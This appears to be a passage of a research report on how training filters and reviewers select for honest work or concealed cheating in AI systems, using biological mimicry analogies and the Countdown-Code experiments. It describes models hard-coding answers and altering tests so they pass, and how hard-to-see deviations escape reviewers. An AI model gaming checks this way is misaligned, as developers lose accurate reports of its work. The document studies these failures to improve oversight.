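A reviewer usually detects some deviations more easily than others. A list of the expected dates in the agent's code is much easier to spot than a plausible formula that works only for the years in the tests.

Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of easy-to-see deviations and 10% of hard-to-see ones. Both kinds pass the tests 95% of the time, and honest runs pass 80% of the time. At the start, 90% of runs are honest and each kind of deviation makes up 5%. After five rounds, the outcome depends on coverage as follows.

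| Coverage | Deviant share of all runs | Hard-to-see share of deviant runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 50% |
| 20% | 14% | 71% |
| 50% | 10% | 94% |
| 100% | 7% | nearly 100% |

More coverage lowers the total amount of deviation but raises the concealed share of what remains, because the check removes the deviations that are easier to see. The developer is still better off with the full check, which leaves deviation at 7% rather than 21%. On this task, hard-to-see deviations also fall from 10% of all runs with no coverage to 7% with full coverage, so the check did not create them.

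Even at full coverage, 85.5% of the hard-to-see runs survive each round, compared with 80% of honest runs, so their ratio to honest runs still grows by about 7% a round. At that rate they would outnumber honest runs after 44 rounds. Full coverage fails to stop this growth whenever pH is below pD(1 − r), with r measured on the hard-to-see runs alone.

On a harder task, more coverage can increase hard-to-see deviations as a share of all runs. If honest runs pass only 35% of the time and everything else stays the same, that share after five rounds is 47% without checks and 83% with full coverage. Total deviation still falls, from 94% to 83%. Full coverage removes the easy-to-see deviations, which would otherwise make up about half of all runs, but hard-to-see deviations take most of that share because honest runs pass so rarely.

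### Random misses and blind spots

At the start of this example, the reviewer with the blind spot catches half the deviations it reads. A tired reviewer who misses deviations at random might also catch half. If honest runs pass 80% of the time and half the runs are checked, deviations fall from 10% to about 6% after five rounds with the tired reviewer, and they keep falling. With the blind-spot reviewer, deviations are at about 10% after five rounds and rising.

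The difference arises because later runs can inherit the property that got a deviation through a blind spot, but not the luck that got one past a tired reviewer. As hard-to-see deviations spread, the average detection rate of the reviewer with the blind spot falls from 50% to about 15%, even though that reviewer's skill hasn't changed. If the developer relied on a detection rate measured before training, they would calculate a break-even coverage of 32%, which would be far too optimistic.

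Starting with fewer hard-to-see deviations delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it, because their growth factor doesn't depend on how common they are. They also don't all have to exist at the start, since a model that keeps producing slightly different shortcuts may eventually produce one that the reviewer misses.

Training experiments support the distinction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies graders that consistently give the wrong reward to answers with a certain property. It finds that performance may improve more slowly, level off or collapse, depending on the type of error. The research synthesis *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds that systematic errors do the most damage when the model can trigger them. Other systematic errors tend to lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm. Random errors mostly delay learning, but they can also lower the final result when the training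 budget is fixed and training penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point.

Testing a grader in advance doesn't rule out exploitation either. *Checking the Checkers* cites a program for grading reasoning steps that withstood direct attempts to construct misleading inputs, but a model still learned to exploit it during reinforcement learning.

### What a penalty adds to dropping

In filtered fine-tuning, the harshest penalty for a flagged run is to drop it, because a developer cannot include a run fewer than zero times. Reinforcement learning allows a harsher penalty, since a developer can score a flagged run below a failed one.

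Let a passing run earn 1, a failing run 0, and a passing run that the reviewer flags −k. The average scores are then

Honest: pH[1 − c·f(1 + k)]

Deviant: pD[1 − c·r(1 + k)]

Setting them equal gives the old break-even coverage divided by 1 + k. On the task where honest work passes 10% of the time, a penalty as large as the reward (k = 1) cuts the required coverage from an impossible 112% to 56%. A penalty can also compensate for weak detection. For hard-to-see deviations on the 35% task, full coverage is enough once k exceeds about 5.3. But a penalty has no effect on a kind of deviation that the reviewer never detects.

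False alarms limit how large the penalty can be. If the reviewer reads every run and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones, then with k = 10 a successful honest run earns −0.1 on average, and the agent would do better by failing on purpose.

Reflection AI's penalty for Beam corresponds to k = 0, since a flagged run scored the same as a failure. Scoring a run as a failure can have a different effect from dropping it. Reinforcement learning compares each run with its group's average, so a failing score discourages the approach that earned it, while a dropped run has no influence. If the developer drops flagged runs before computing the average, whether or not they passed the tests, the remaining deviant runs still pass 95% of the time, more often than the honest ones. Dropping therefore slows the spread of deviation but cannot reverse it unless the reviewer catches every case. The break-even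 formula applies to reinforcement learning only if flagged runs stay in the group with a failing score.

Penalties matter most for the agent that tries the honest approach and deviates only if it fails. Dropping its flagged runs, or scoring them as failures, costs this agent nothing, because those runs would have failed anyway. Compared with an agent that accepts its failures, it gains

(1 − pH) · pD · [1 − c·r(1 + k)]

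With k = 0, the gain is positive unless the reviewer reads every run and catches every deviation. This is true even on easy tasks, where the break-even coverage for plain deviation was only 20%. To remove the gain, the developer must make c·r(1 + k) at least 1. With half the runs checked and a detection rate of 80%, the penalty must be at least 1.5 times the reward for passing. The formula ignores the time the fallback takes and the errors it introduces.

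### Laboratories selected on publications

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models scientific careers with a similar structure, where the visible result is a publication and the audit is an attempt to repeat the study. It simulates 100 laboratories that never cheat but differ in effort, on a scale from 1 to 100. One hypothesis in ten is true, and every lab detects a true one 80% of the time. A lab mistakes a false hypothesis for a true one 5% of the time at the starting effort of 75, and 67% of the time at an effort of 1.

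Journals in the model publish new results only if they are positive, so a careful lab can publish 12.5% of its new studies and a careless one 68%. Careless labs also work 1.6 times as fast, which means they publish almost nine times as much. At each step an old lab closes, and a new one copies the methods of the most successful of ten labs drawn at random, with occasional small changes. Without replication, effort declined and false results multiplied.

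Smaldino and McElreath then required labs to spend 25% or 50% of their studies repeating published findings. A new publication earned a lab 1 point, and a successful replication by someone else earned it another 0.1. A failed replication cost it 100 points. Effort fell more slowly but still reached the bottom, even when half of all studies were replications. (These shares are not coverage in the earlier sense, because labs chose findings at random from up to a million papers, testing some repeatedly and others never.)

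One reason is that the labs compete to be the best of ten, not to have a good average. In a simpler version of the model, where half the labs were careful and half were less careful, more replication could give the careful labs the higher average score. But the top scorers were still less careful labs that had escaped detection.

Suppose five of the ten labs are careful and score 8 points each. The other five are careless and score 12 each, but lose 100 if an audit finds that their results don't replicate. If each careless lab has an independent 70% chance of being caught, the careless labs average −58 points, but there is still an 83% chance that at least one goes uncaught and wins the contest. If labs were judged by their average scores, audits would only have to catch 4% of careless labs to remove their advantage. Under the best-of-ten rule, audits would have to catch 87% to give the careful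 labs an even chance of winning, and raising the penalty to 1,000 points would not change that figure.

AI developers use both kinds of selection. Reinforcement learning that scores every run responds roughly to average scores, so a heavy penalty can compensate for infrequent checks. A developer who keeps only the best of ten runs, or the best of ten trained models, is running a contest like the one between the labs. In that kind of contest, a heavy penalty achieves much less when detection is rare.

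The auditors in this model also get worse over time, because they are the labs themselves. A careful lab that repeats a false finding exposes it 95% of the time, while a lab at minimum effort does so 33% of the time. Both fail to confirm 20% of true findings. By the end, the audit barely distinguishes good work from bad. The same could happen to a developer who uses copies of the AI being trained to review its runs.

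Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and confirmed the results for fixed replication rates. They found a coding error in the version where labs could evolve their own replication rate. After the correction, replication rose to nearly 100% of studies before falling again, but effort still declined because quick, careless replications were an easy way to publish.

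### When audits and effort do protect good work

Much lighter auditing succeeded when it changed the labs' behavior directly. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, added random audits of whole labs to the same model. Auditors examined a lab's full record of at least 50 papers and closed the lab if its rate of false positives was in the worst third. The audited lab, its parent and its offspring then increased their effort. Without audits, 0.2% of simulations avoided a collapse in quality, compared with 95% when auditors examined 1.94% of papers.

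That figure doesn't mean that an AI developer could rely on dropping flagged runs from a 2% sample. With 1.35% of papers audited, 71% of Barnett and colleagues' simulations avoided the collapse. That share fell to 0.4% when audits closed bad labs but nobody increased their effort, and rose to 90% when effort increased but no lab closed. Almost all of the benefit came from the assumed increase in effort, which is more like training a model on corrected versions of its bad runs than deleting those runs. Audits also failed in every simulation that started with an effort of 50 or lower.

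A random error of about 20% in the auditors' counts did no harm, since each audit covered many papers. The simulation did not include auditors who always missed the same kind of mistake.

The closest parallel to dropping flagged runs is peer review. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, had reviewers block false results with probability r. If a is a lab's rate of false positives, their assumptions imply that it publishes this share of its studies:

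0.08 + 0.9 · a · (1 − r)

With r at 90%, a careful lab (a = 5%) publishes about 8% of its studies, and a lab that calls every result positive publishes 17%. The careless lab publishes more at any r below 100%, because it loses nothing when a result is blocked. The agent with a fallback has the same advantage. Unless funders also rewarded rigor, review in the simulations had to be nearly perfect to protect the labs' methods. Somewhat weaker review improved the published literature, but the labs remained careless.

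Rewarding rigor directly worked much better. When funders held a lottery but excluded labs with false-positive rates of 30% or more, the share of false findings in the literature often fell by 60%. This approach requires measuring how labs work, which is harder than counting papers.

In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) question an earlier assumption that effort does not help a lab find publishable results. In their model, a lab that puts more effort into theory picks better hypotheses. When effort could raise the chance of testing a true hypothesis from 1% to 25%, careful science became stable without any replication. It did not become stable when every lab got the better hypotheses regardless of effort, because careful labs then had no advantage in finding them.

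Careless science remained stable too, so the outcome depended on where the labs started. Replication alone could not stop good science from declining, but in some simulations where theory alone was not enough, devoting 10% of studies to replication turned a decline into lasting improvement.

In an AI system, the equivalent of better hypotheses is more skill at succeeding honestly. The model above keeps the honest pass rate, pH, fixed, but training usually raises it. Suppose again that honest runs pass 35% of the time, half the runs are checked, and 1% of runs are deviant at the start. If the honest pass rate rises by 10 percentage points after each round, deviations peak at 2.1% and fall to 1.4% by the end of the fifth round, compared with 10% when the pass rate stays fixed. If the deviations improve instead, or the agent finds one that the reviewer cannot see, checking half the runs may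 no longer be enough.

Fixed rates also leave out connections between tasks. All of an agent's runs come from the same weights, whereas each lab has its own habits. Penalizing written-in answers on one task might reduce them on thousands of others, or it might teach the agent to disguise them everywhere. Measuring training pressures with Apollo Research's framework could show how much the real process differs from a model with two kinds of run and constant rates.

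## Mimicry in animals and weeds as a test of the analogy

The five-step argument resembles mimicry, in which one species evolves to look like another because the resemblance changes how a third species, often a predator, treats it. A bird that judges insects by color acts as a kind of outcome filter, since it eats the ones that look edible and leaves the rest to breed. This filtering has produced both insects with real defenses and undefended insects that look like them.

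### Fakes, real defenses and shared warnings

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species resembles a harmful one, called the model. Some nonvenomous snakes have the colored rings of coral snakes, and droneflies have the stripes of honeybees. Predators that avoid the model also avoid the mimic, which is protected without producing venom or a sting. In Müllerian mimicry, both species have a real defense and share a warning signal. Monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste unpleasant, so a bird that tries either one learns to avoid both.

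Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, define deception in a way that covers animals as well as people and does not require an intention. A trait mimics a model if its function is to put an observer in the same mental state as the model would, by partly copying the model. The mimicry is deceptive if that state is false, as when a bird takes a dronefly for a bee. A bird that sees a viceroy can't tell whether it is a viceroy or a monarch, but the bird lacks information rather than holding a false belief, so Müllerian mimicry of this kind usually isn't deceptive.

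On this account, a function can come from natural selection or from a person's intentions. The first write-in that a coding agent produces by chance has neither source, so it is a concealed deviation but not yet deceptive mimicry. If training then makes write-ins common because they pass the tests just as repairs do, they arguably acquire the function of deceiving, even if the agent doesn't aim to deceive. The definition also requires an observer whose states can be true or false. Whether a test program qualifies is debatable, but a developer who reads "all tests passed" and concludes that the bug is gone certainly does.

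How well Batesian mimicry works depends on how common the mimics are and how much it costs to attack the model. Suppose that eating a mimic is worth b to a bird, attacking a model costs c, and a share m of the look-alikes are mimics. If the bird can't tell them apart, attacking pays on average when

m > c/(b + c)

If a sting harms a bird four times as much as a meal benefits it, the bird should avoid every insect with the warning pattern until mimics make up 80% of them. Past that point, the warning no longer protects either the mimics or their models. Batesian mimicry therefore tends to limit itself, whereas in Müllerian mimicry each additional defended insect strengthens the warning. A fixed set of software tests has no such limit, because it keeps passing written-in answers no matter how many it has already passed.

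The predator's ability to tell prey apart also matters. *The Relationship between Sympatric Defended Species Depends upon Predators' Discriminatory Behaviour* reports an experiment with mildly and moderately distasteful prey. Ten birds were given prey that looked alike, and another ten were given prey that looked different. Overall, the resemblance made no detectable difference to how many of either kind the birds ate. But six birds in the second group had learned to discriminate, and they ate more of the mild prey than the birds given look-alikes did. This suggests that resemblance protected the mild prey only against predators that would otherwise have singled it out, but the evidence is weak because it comes from six birds and only just reached statistical significance.

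The experiment also shows that the boundary between fake and real defenses is not sharp. A mildly toxic species that resembles a very toxic one can help it by teaching predators to stay away, or harm it by making the warning less reliable. Halpin, Skelhorn and colleagues (2017) call the harmful case quasi-Batesian in *The Impact of Detoxification Costs and Predation Risk on Foraging*. An AI run can also mix genuine work with faking. For example, an agent might fix the leap-year rule for most years but hard-code the answer for 1900.

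Warning colors are valuable because of the real defenses behind them. For *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic?*, Thompson and Portugal (2025) put out green pastry caterpillars and black-and-yellow ones for wild birds in the UK. When both kinds were edible, neither survived better. After the researchers added bitter quinine to the black-and-yellow ones, birds attacked them less than the green ones.

If toxins are only a small burden to an animal, a mimic gains little by going without them. Biologists disagree about how large the burden is. *Intragroup and intragenomic conflict over chemical defense against predators* reports plenty of evidence that defenses can be a heavy burden. *Condition dependence in biosynthesized chemical defenses*, a study of *Heliconius* butterflies, concludes that trade-offs between chemical defense and other traits are not particularly common in plant-eating insects with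 warning colors. So biology gives no general answer to how burdensome honest signaling is.

### Blue jays and digital moths

Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, tested whether predation causes prey to evolve better concealment. Four captive blue jays searched a computer screen for digital moths, small gray triangles on a speckled background. Half the trials showed one moth and half showed none. A jay that pecked a moth got a food pellet, and a jay that found nothing pecked a green circle to start the next trial.

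Each moth's wing pattern came from a string of digital genes. The jays searched once for each of the 200 moths in a generation, and a program then bred the next 200 by combining the parents' genes and adding random mutations. Overlooked moths were 2.5 times as likely to become parents as the average detected moth. Among detected moths, those that took longer to find were slightly more likely to become parents. Bond and Kamil ran the experiment three times from the same starting population, for 100 generations each time.

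They compared the three lines with two sets of 200 simulated lines. In one set, every moth had the same chance of breeding. In the other, a formula based on the jays' average performance favored moths that were harder to see, regardless of how common their pattern was.

Under selection by the jays, the average camouflage score rose from 0.47 to 0.60, and a measure of diversity rose from 0.27 to 0.53. Camouflage also improved a little without selection, because the starting moths happened to be easier to see than moths shaped by mutation alone, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the jays' effect. But all three lines selected by the jays ended up significantly better camouflaged than the lines without selection.

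The greater diversity probably came from the way jays search. After finding one moth, a jay tends to look for others like it, so an unusual moth is more likely to escape. Among the best-camouflaged moths, the ones that differed most from the last moth found were the hardest to detect. The formula, which ignored how common a pattern was, produced better camouflage than the jays did, but less diversity.

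A fixed test suite is more like the formula than like the jays. If the comparison holds, a fixed suite would push an AI system toward its most reliable trick, while reviewers who look for tricks they have recently caught would face a wider range of tricks. A check can also have a blind spot, as the jays did in an earlier experiment by Bond and Kamil. The jays rarely found one newly introduced type of moth, and it drove every other type to extinction.

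But these moths had no honest way to survive, such as becoming bitter or growing a sting, so selection could only favor those that were harder to find. The equivalent in the leap-year example would be to remove the real repairs and watch write-ins replace deleted tests. Like the five-step argument, the experiment therefore doesn't compare concealment with honest success.

### Why rough mimics survive

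Many hoverflies have a wasp's yellow and black stripes but are easy to recognize as flies from their shape and flight. If predators kept selecting for a closer resemblance, such mimics might be expected to become nearly perfect. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* describes tests from 1935 in which Mostler offered bees, wasps and their mimics to inexperienced birds. At first the birds attacked them all. After an encounter with a wasp, they also avoided fairly crude mimics.

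According to *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* (2023), most studies find that predators eat inaccurate mimics more often than accurate ones, but less often than prey with no resemblance. Biologists have several explanations for why selection doesn't remove inaccurate mimics.

One explanation for why poor mimics persist is that predators lack information. McLean and Herberstein (2021), in *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, tested four hypotheses on Australian species that mimic ants and found support only for this one. In their model, predators must choose prey while still learning, so they may never learn to tell poor mimics from the species they imitate.

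Another explanation is that mistakes are too harmful to the predator. By the formula above, a bird should avoid any insect whose chance of being a wasp is greater than b/(b + c). This threshold is 20% if a sting does four times as much harm as a meal does good, and 5% if it does nineteen times as much. A rough resemblance may be enough to raise the chance above the threshold, and a closer one then adds no protection.

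The resemblance may also be better than it looks to people, since birds see differently, or a mimic may be a compromise between several models. *Ecological and Evolutionary Processes Drive the Origin and Maintenance of Imperfect Mimicry* notes that some hoverflies don't match any particular bee or wasp. Birds might also be instinctively wary of certain patterns, and even a crude mimic could trigger that wariness. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with chicks, which were slightly slower to open dishes marked with warning patterns but did not attack the stimuli in a different order. The researchers concluded that the results did not strongly support the idea for hoverflies.

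Under most of these explanations, a mimic only has to be good enough that its predators avoid it. A write-in, likewise, only has to pass the tests. If the filter never uses the code, it puts no pressure on the agent to disguise a list of expected dates, and a person who opens the file may spot the list immediately. But if the developer drops the runs that the person flags, write-ins may become harder to spot, as the model of easy- and hard-to-see deviations showed.

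### Cheats and birds that taste first

Automimicry is cheating within a defended species. Some butterflies, for example, carry their species' warning pattern but little or no toxin. Predators learn from toxic butterflies to avoid the pattern, which protects the cheats too. If predators judged by color alone, the cheats would have an advantage whenever toxins were a burden to produce or carry.

Tasting can remove this advantage. Skelhorn and Rowe (2006), in *Avian predators taste-reject aposematic prey on the basis of their chemical defence*, showed that birds can taste an insect and decide whether to eat it based on how well defended that individual is. The bird first screens prey by color, which takes little effort, and then tastes some of them, which takes more effort.

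An invented example shows how birds that taste before eating can favor real toxins. Suppose birds attack 30% of the butterflies with a warning pattern. If the birds ate everything they attacked, 70% of both toxic butterflies and nontoxic cheats would survive. If they instead taste first and release 80% of the toxic ones unharmed, 94% of toxic butterflies survive, but still only 70% of cheats. Selection then favors producing toxin as long as doing so reduces a butterfly's offspring by less than about a quarter.

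The attack rate here corresponds to oversight coverage. If the warning worked so well that birds attacked only 3% of the butterflies, survival would be 99.4% for the toxic ones and 97% for the cheats. Selection would then favor producing toxin only if doing so reduced a butterfly's offspring by less than 2.4%. As with break-even coverage, the amount of checking needed depends on the size of the cheat's advantage. A trusted signal is also checked less often, which makes cheating safer.

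Birds may correct for this by tasting more when a signal becomes unreliable. He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022), in *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, tested this in six parks in Nanning, China, and six in Kyoto, Japan. For four days, they put out 100 mealworms a day in each park on squares of one color. Some contained bitter quinine and the rest only water. The share of harmless mealworms, the mimics, ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. As controls, they also put out harmless mealworms on squares of another color.

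Birds tasted and rejected the most mealworms when 40% or 60% were harmless, the mixtures in which color was least informative. Across all the mixtures, they rejected 11% of the mealworms in Nanning and 14% in Kyoto, compared with 1% and 5.5% of the controls.

But each city had only one park for each mixture, so differences between parks could explain part of the pattern. In Kyoto, rejection of the controls also varied between parks, although all the controls were harmless. In Nanning, the share of attacked prey that birds rejected fell as harmless mealworms became more common, rather than peaking in the middle.

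The experiment measured the birds' choices, not the prey's survival, and "rejected" mealworms often had a punctured body or a missing head. In nature, tasting favors toxic prey only if the prey usually survive being tasted. Developers, by contrast, can read an honest run without damaging it, but they can still harm honest work through false alarms.

Tasting by predators can also shape the prey's defenses. In experiments with chicks and colored crumbs, Skelhorn and Rowe (2005) found that the birds rejected a larger proportion of prey with rare defense chemicals than of prey with common ones. A rejected insect lives, so this could help rare toxins spread. A code reviewer who is suspicious of anything unfamiliar would instead make unfamiliar behavior rarer, because the developer drops the runs that the reviewer rejects.

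In their review of predator learning, Skelhorn, Halpin and Rowe (2016) argue that predators both learn to avoid warning signals and decide when it is worth gathering information about prey. A developer could copy this approach by assigning reviewers to the tasks where a passing result is the weakest evidence that the work was genuine.

### Barnyard grass and rye

People have selected for mimicry too. In Vavilovian mimicry, named after the Soviet plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov, weeds come to resemble crops because farmers unintentionally spare the weeds that look most like the crop.

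Common barnyard grass sprawls along the ground and often has red stems. A form that grows in Asian rice fields stands upright and has green stems, like rice. *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes research comparing the genomes of the two forms. The rice-like form emerged in the Yangtze River region about 1,000 years ago, as the population and the demand for rice were growing. The genomes showed signs of selection in regions that affect the plant's shape, including a gene that controls the angle of its shoots.

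Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, attributes the mimicry to generations of hand weeding, in which farmers pulled the plants that stood out. The mimic never became widespread in the main rice-growing region of the United States, although ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed there. Olsen suggests this is because American farmers rely on machines, so looking like rice gives a weed little protection. That fits the theory, but the two regions differ in many other ways.

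Rye may have started in the same way. Vavilov proposed that the ancestors of cultivated rye and oats were weeds that came to resemble wheat and so escaped weeding, as Williams (2020) explains in *Genomics Reveals How Humans Can Inadvertently Drive Plant Mimicry*. According to *Genetic diversity and relationship between domesticated rye and its wild relatives* (Schreiber, Himmelbach and colleagues, 2018), wild rye first became a weed in wheat and barley fields, where it may have evolved larger seeds and stalks that held on to them until harvest. Farmers later noticed how well it did in the north and began to sow it deliberately.

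The two plants may have turned out differently partly because the filters tested different things. Hand weeding removed young plants that looked different from the crop, so it favored weeds with the crop's stem color and posture, traits that don't make a plant more useful as food. Harvesting favored rye whose seeds stayed on the stalk until farmers collected them along with the wheat. That trait helped rye get back into the field with the next year's seed, and it is also useful in a crop. A filter that tests something close to the real goal can therefore turn a deviation into something valuable.

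Where rye grew also affected its domestication. Rye tolerates frost and yields more than wheat on poor soils, so it was worth growing where wheat did badly. Martin Mascher, a coauthor of the study by Schreiber and colleagues, says in AZoLifeSciences' *Research elucidates why cultivated rye is less resistant than wild species* (2022) that rye could be domesticated only after it reached Europe, because there were no wild varieties there to interfere. Rye can't fertilize itself, and its pollen can travel several kilometers, so nearby wild rye would have kept mixing its genes into the crop.

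Vavilov's account of rye is plausible but hard to confirm in detail. Schreiber and colleagues found only weak genetic differences between domesticated rye and its wild ancestor, probably because the two kept interbreeding. Later genome sequencing supports the idea that domesticated rye descends from weedy rye, but that alone doesn't show that resembling wheat protected the weed from farmers.

Barnyard grass also had the potential to become a crop. According to *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, another variety of the same species gave rise to barnyard millet, a grain grown in East Asia. The outcome therefore depended on how people selected the plants, not only on which species they started with.

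### What carries over to AI filters

Natural selection can spread a fake even when nothing intends to deceive, and the fake only has to be good enough to pass the filter it faces. Both points apply to AI training because they require only variation, inheritance and a filter with limited information. But AI systems differ from mimics in ways that can favor either honest work or concealed deviation.

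At least in principle, every AI variant can succeed by doing the task properly. A coding agent that hardcodes answers on one run can attempt the real repair on the next, whereas a hoverfly can't grow a sting and barnyard grass can't become rice. The moth experiment and the rice fields don't test genuine performance against concealed deviation, so they can't show that concealment would win. Automimicry is a closer parallel because toxic butterflies and their nontoxic mimics belong to the same species, and the balance between them depends on how much of a burden the toxin is to the butterflies that carry it and how often predators taste them.

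AI variants can also switch strategy from one task to the next, whereas a hoverfly keeps its stripes for life. A single model might deviate only on hard tasks, or only on those that reviewers don't check. A bird that tastes a butterfly learns something lasting about that individual, but a reviewer who examines one run learns less about how the same model will behave on other tasks.

Predators adjust through learning and evolution, but AI developers can change the filter by adding hidden tests, inspecting the code or rewarding an agent for stopping to ask. They can try to make it test something closer to the real goal, as harvesting did with rye. But a new filter still creates new selection. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, a post about the barnyard grass research, raises the question of whether herbicides are now undoing the weed's resemblance to rice. Where farmers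 have turned to herbicides, barnyard grass has evolved resistance to several of them.

Developers may also get feedback more slowly than predators do. A jay that overlooks a moth immediately loses out on a food pellet, but a developer may not discover for months that a passing run left the bug in place.

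## Experiments in which a program checks the result

Training experiments can show whether honest work or cheating spreads when the same model can do either, which the studies of moths and weeds cannot show. In the clearest experiments, a program gives the reward and the researchers can check separately whether the model did the work.

### A puzzle with two scores

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a task from an arithmetic game. The model must combine a few given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, it can reach 57 from 6, 10, 83 and 96 with 83 − 96/6 − 10. The model receives the puzzle as two files, one for the solution and one containing the test, and returns both. It can fill in a valid solution, or it can change the puzzle or the test so that the test passes anyway.

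The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. The true reward is 1 only if the model's answer solves the original puzzle, which a separate program checks. Khalifa and colleagues count a run as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, so every hack is a concealed deviation. They trained the models on the proxy reward plus a reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only to measure the effect.

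The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit a loophole at about the time their true reward stopped rising. The other six got better at the real task, even though they could have used the same loophole throughout.

This supports the view that filtering by outcomes usually favors honest work, even though a successful change to the test always passes and an honest attempt sometimes fails. The six models probably stayed honest because they almost never tried the hack, so training had nothing to reinforce. The next experiment tested this explanation by giving the models a few examples of hacking.

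### What 190 hacks among 15,599 examples did

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's successful runs before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues did the same with runs by OpenAI's o4-mini. They filtered only by outcome, keeping the 15,599 runs that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find a solution.

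Almost all the runs passed, so the filter barely changed the share of hacks. That share rose later, during reinforcement learning.

After fine-tuning on the 15,599 runs, the six models that had stayed honest still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning with the same reward as before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started to exploit the loophole within about 100 training steps, and at their peak they hacked in 80% to 90% of runs. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96% of the time when it always chose its most likely next word, and 85% when it chose partly by chance. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

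Khalifa and colleagues then removed every hack from the examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward rose to about 0.78, higher than in any other version of the experiment. With the same loophole and reward, the model either solved most of the puzzles or cheated on nearly all of them, depending on about 1% of its earlier examples.

Such a small share can matter because, in this training, the model attempts each puzzle eight times and the program compares the eight results. By a rough calculation, if 1% of attempts are hacks, about 8% of these groups contain at least one, so training soon has hacks to reward. If one attempt in a million is a hack, a full training run of about 160,000 attempts will probably contain none.

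The model also stopped solving puzzles that it could have solved. Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96% of the time, but the version trained on clean examples solved about 78% of puzzles, so roughly three quarters of all puzzles must be ones that the model hacked but could have learned to solve. This can happen because the hack always works. An agent that always cheats passes as often as one that cheats only as a last resort, so the reward gives the model no reason to try the puzzle first.

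Khalifa and colleagues tested how the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data affects hacking. They fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, replacing honest runs with hacks to vary the share. They then applied the same reinforcement learning and measured how often each model hacked.

| Model | 5% hacks in the examples | 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80% of runs | About 80%, reached sooner |
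| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | About 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | About 45–52% |

More hacks in the examples made hacking start earlier, and in two of the models hacking also ended at a higher level. Other factors mattered too, because Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% with about 190 hacks among 15,599 examples but reached 80% with 100 among 2,000. The smaller set had a higher share of hacks and far fewer honest solutions, and either difference could explain the result.

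Training on honest examples may also make a model less likely to hack. Qwen2.5-3B hacked in about 60% of runs when it began reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first, but in 19% after fine-tuning on 1,900 honest runs and 100 hacks. The honest runs may have taught it enough arithmetic to reduce the advantage of hacking.

Hacking also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions passing the visible tests that were hacks rose from 3% to 38% after the full training. These hacks were of a different kind, such as hard-coding the expected answers. On harder programming problems, the rate was 14%. These figures are approximate because another language model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial.

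Khalifa and colleagues also tried to suppress hacking during reinforcement learning. Cutting the reward for a hack by 25%, 50% or 75% brought hacking below 20%, and the true reward kept improving. But a hack still received more reward than an honest failure, so the model could increase its reward by cheating as a last resort. Instructions not to tamper with the test also reduced hacking, but the stricter wording reduced the true reward to zero. With inoculation prompting, an instruction allowed the model to hack during training. The model hacked in nearly every training run, but almost never after the researchers removed that instruction.

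Removing the hacks beforehand worked best, but it required an exact check of every example. Exact checks are easy for arithmetic, but a developer training an agent to repair large programs usually doesn't have one.

### Whether the reasoning improves with the answer

A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning without altering the test. The theorem from Wen and colleagues predicts that rewarding a model only for correct answers will make sound reasoning more common, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than bad reasoning does. They also measured whether this happened in practice.

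Researchers often measure a model by its chance of getting at least one right answer in K attempts, called Pass@K. With enough attempts, untrained models often catch up with trained ones, and some researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning only helps a model find solutions it could already reach. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's right answers were luck. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the reasoning and the answer are both correct. If D of G sampled attempts meet that standard, then

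CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts give the right answer but only 2 of those have sound reasoning. Ten attempts picked at random have a 67% chance of including a right answer, but only a 19% chance of including one with sound reasoning.

Checking thousands of long solutions by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge them. The model checked each solution three times, and they reported separate results for solutions it accepted at least once, at least twice, and all three times. They also checked some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand.

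A version of Qwen2.5-32B that was rewarded only for correct final answers during training scored higher on CoT-Pass@K than the original model on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. It did so at every K up to 1,024. The original model could not have memorized the 2025 problems, because they were published after its training data was collected. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, and it had no advantage on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

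Wen and colleagues also repeated the training to see when the improvement began. Among right answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. On harder questions, right answers also became common faster than sound reasoning did. The reward therefore improved the reasoning, but counting right answers alone would overstate the improvement.

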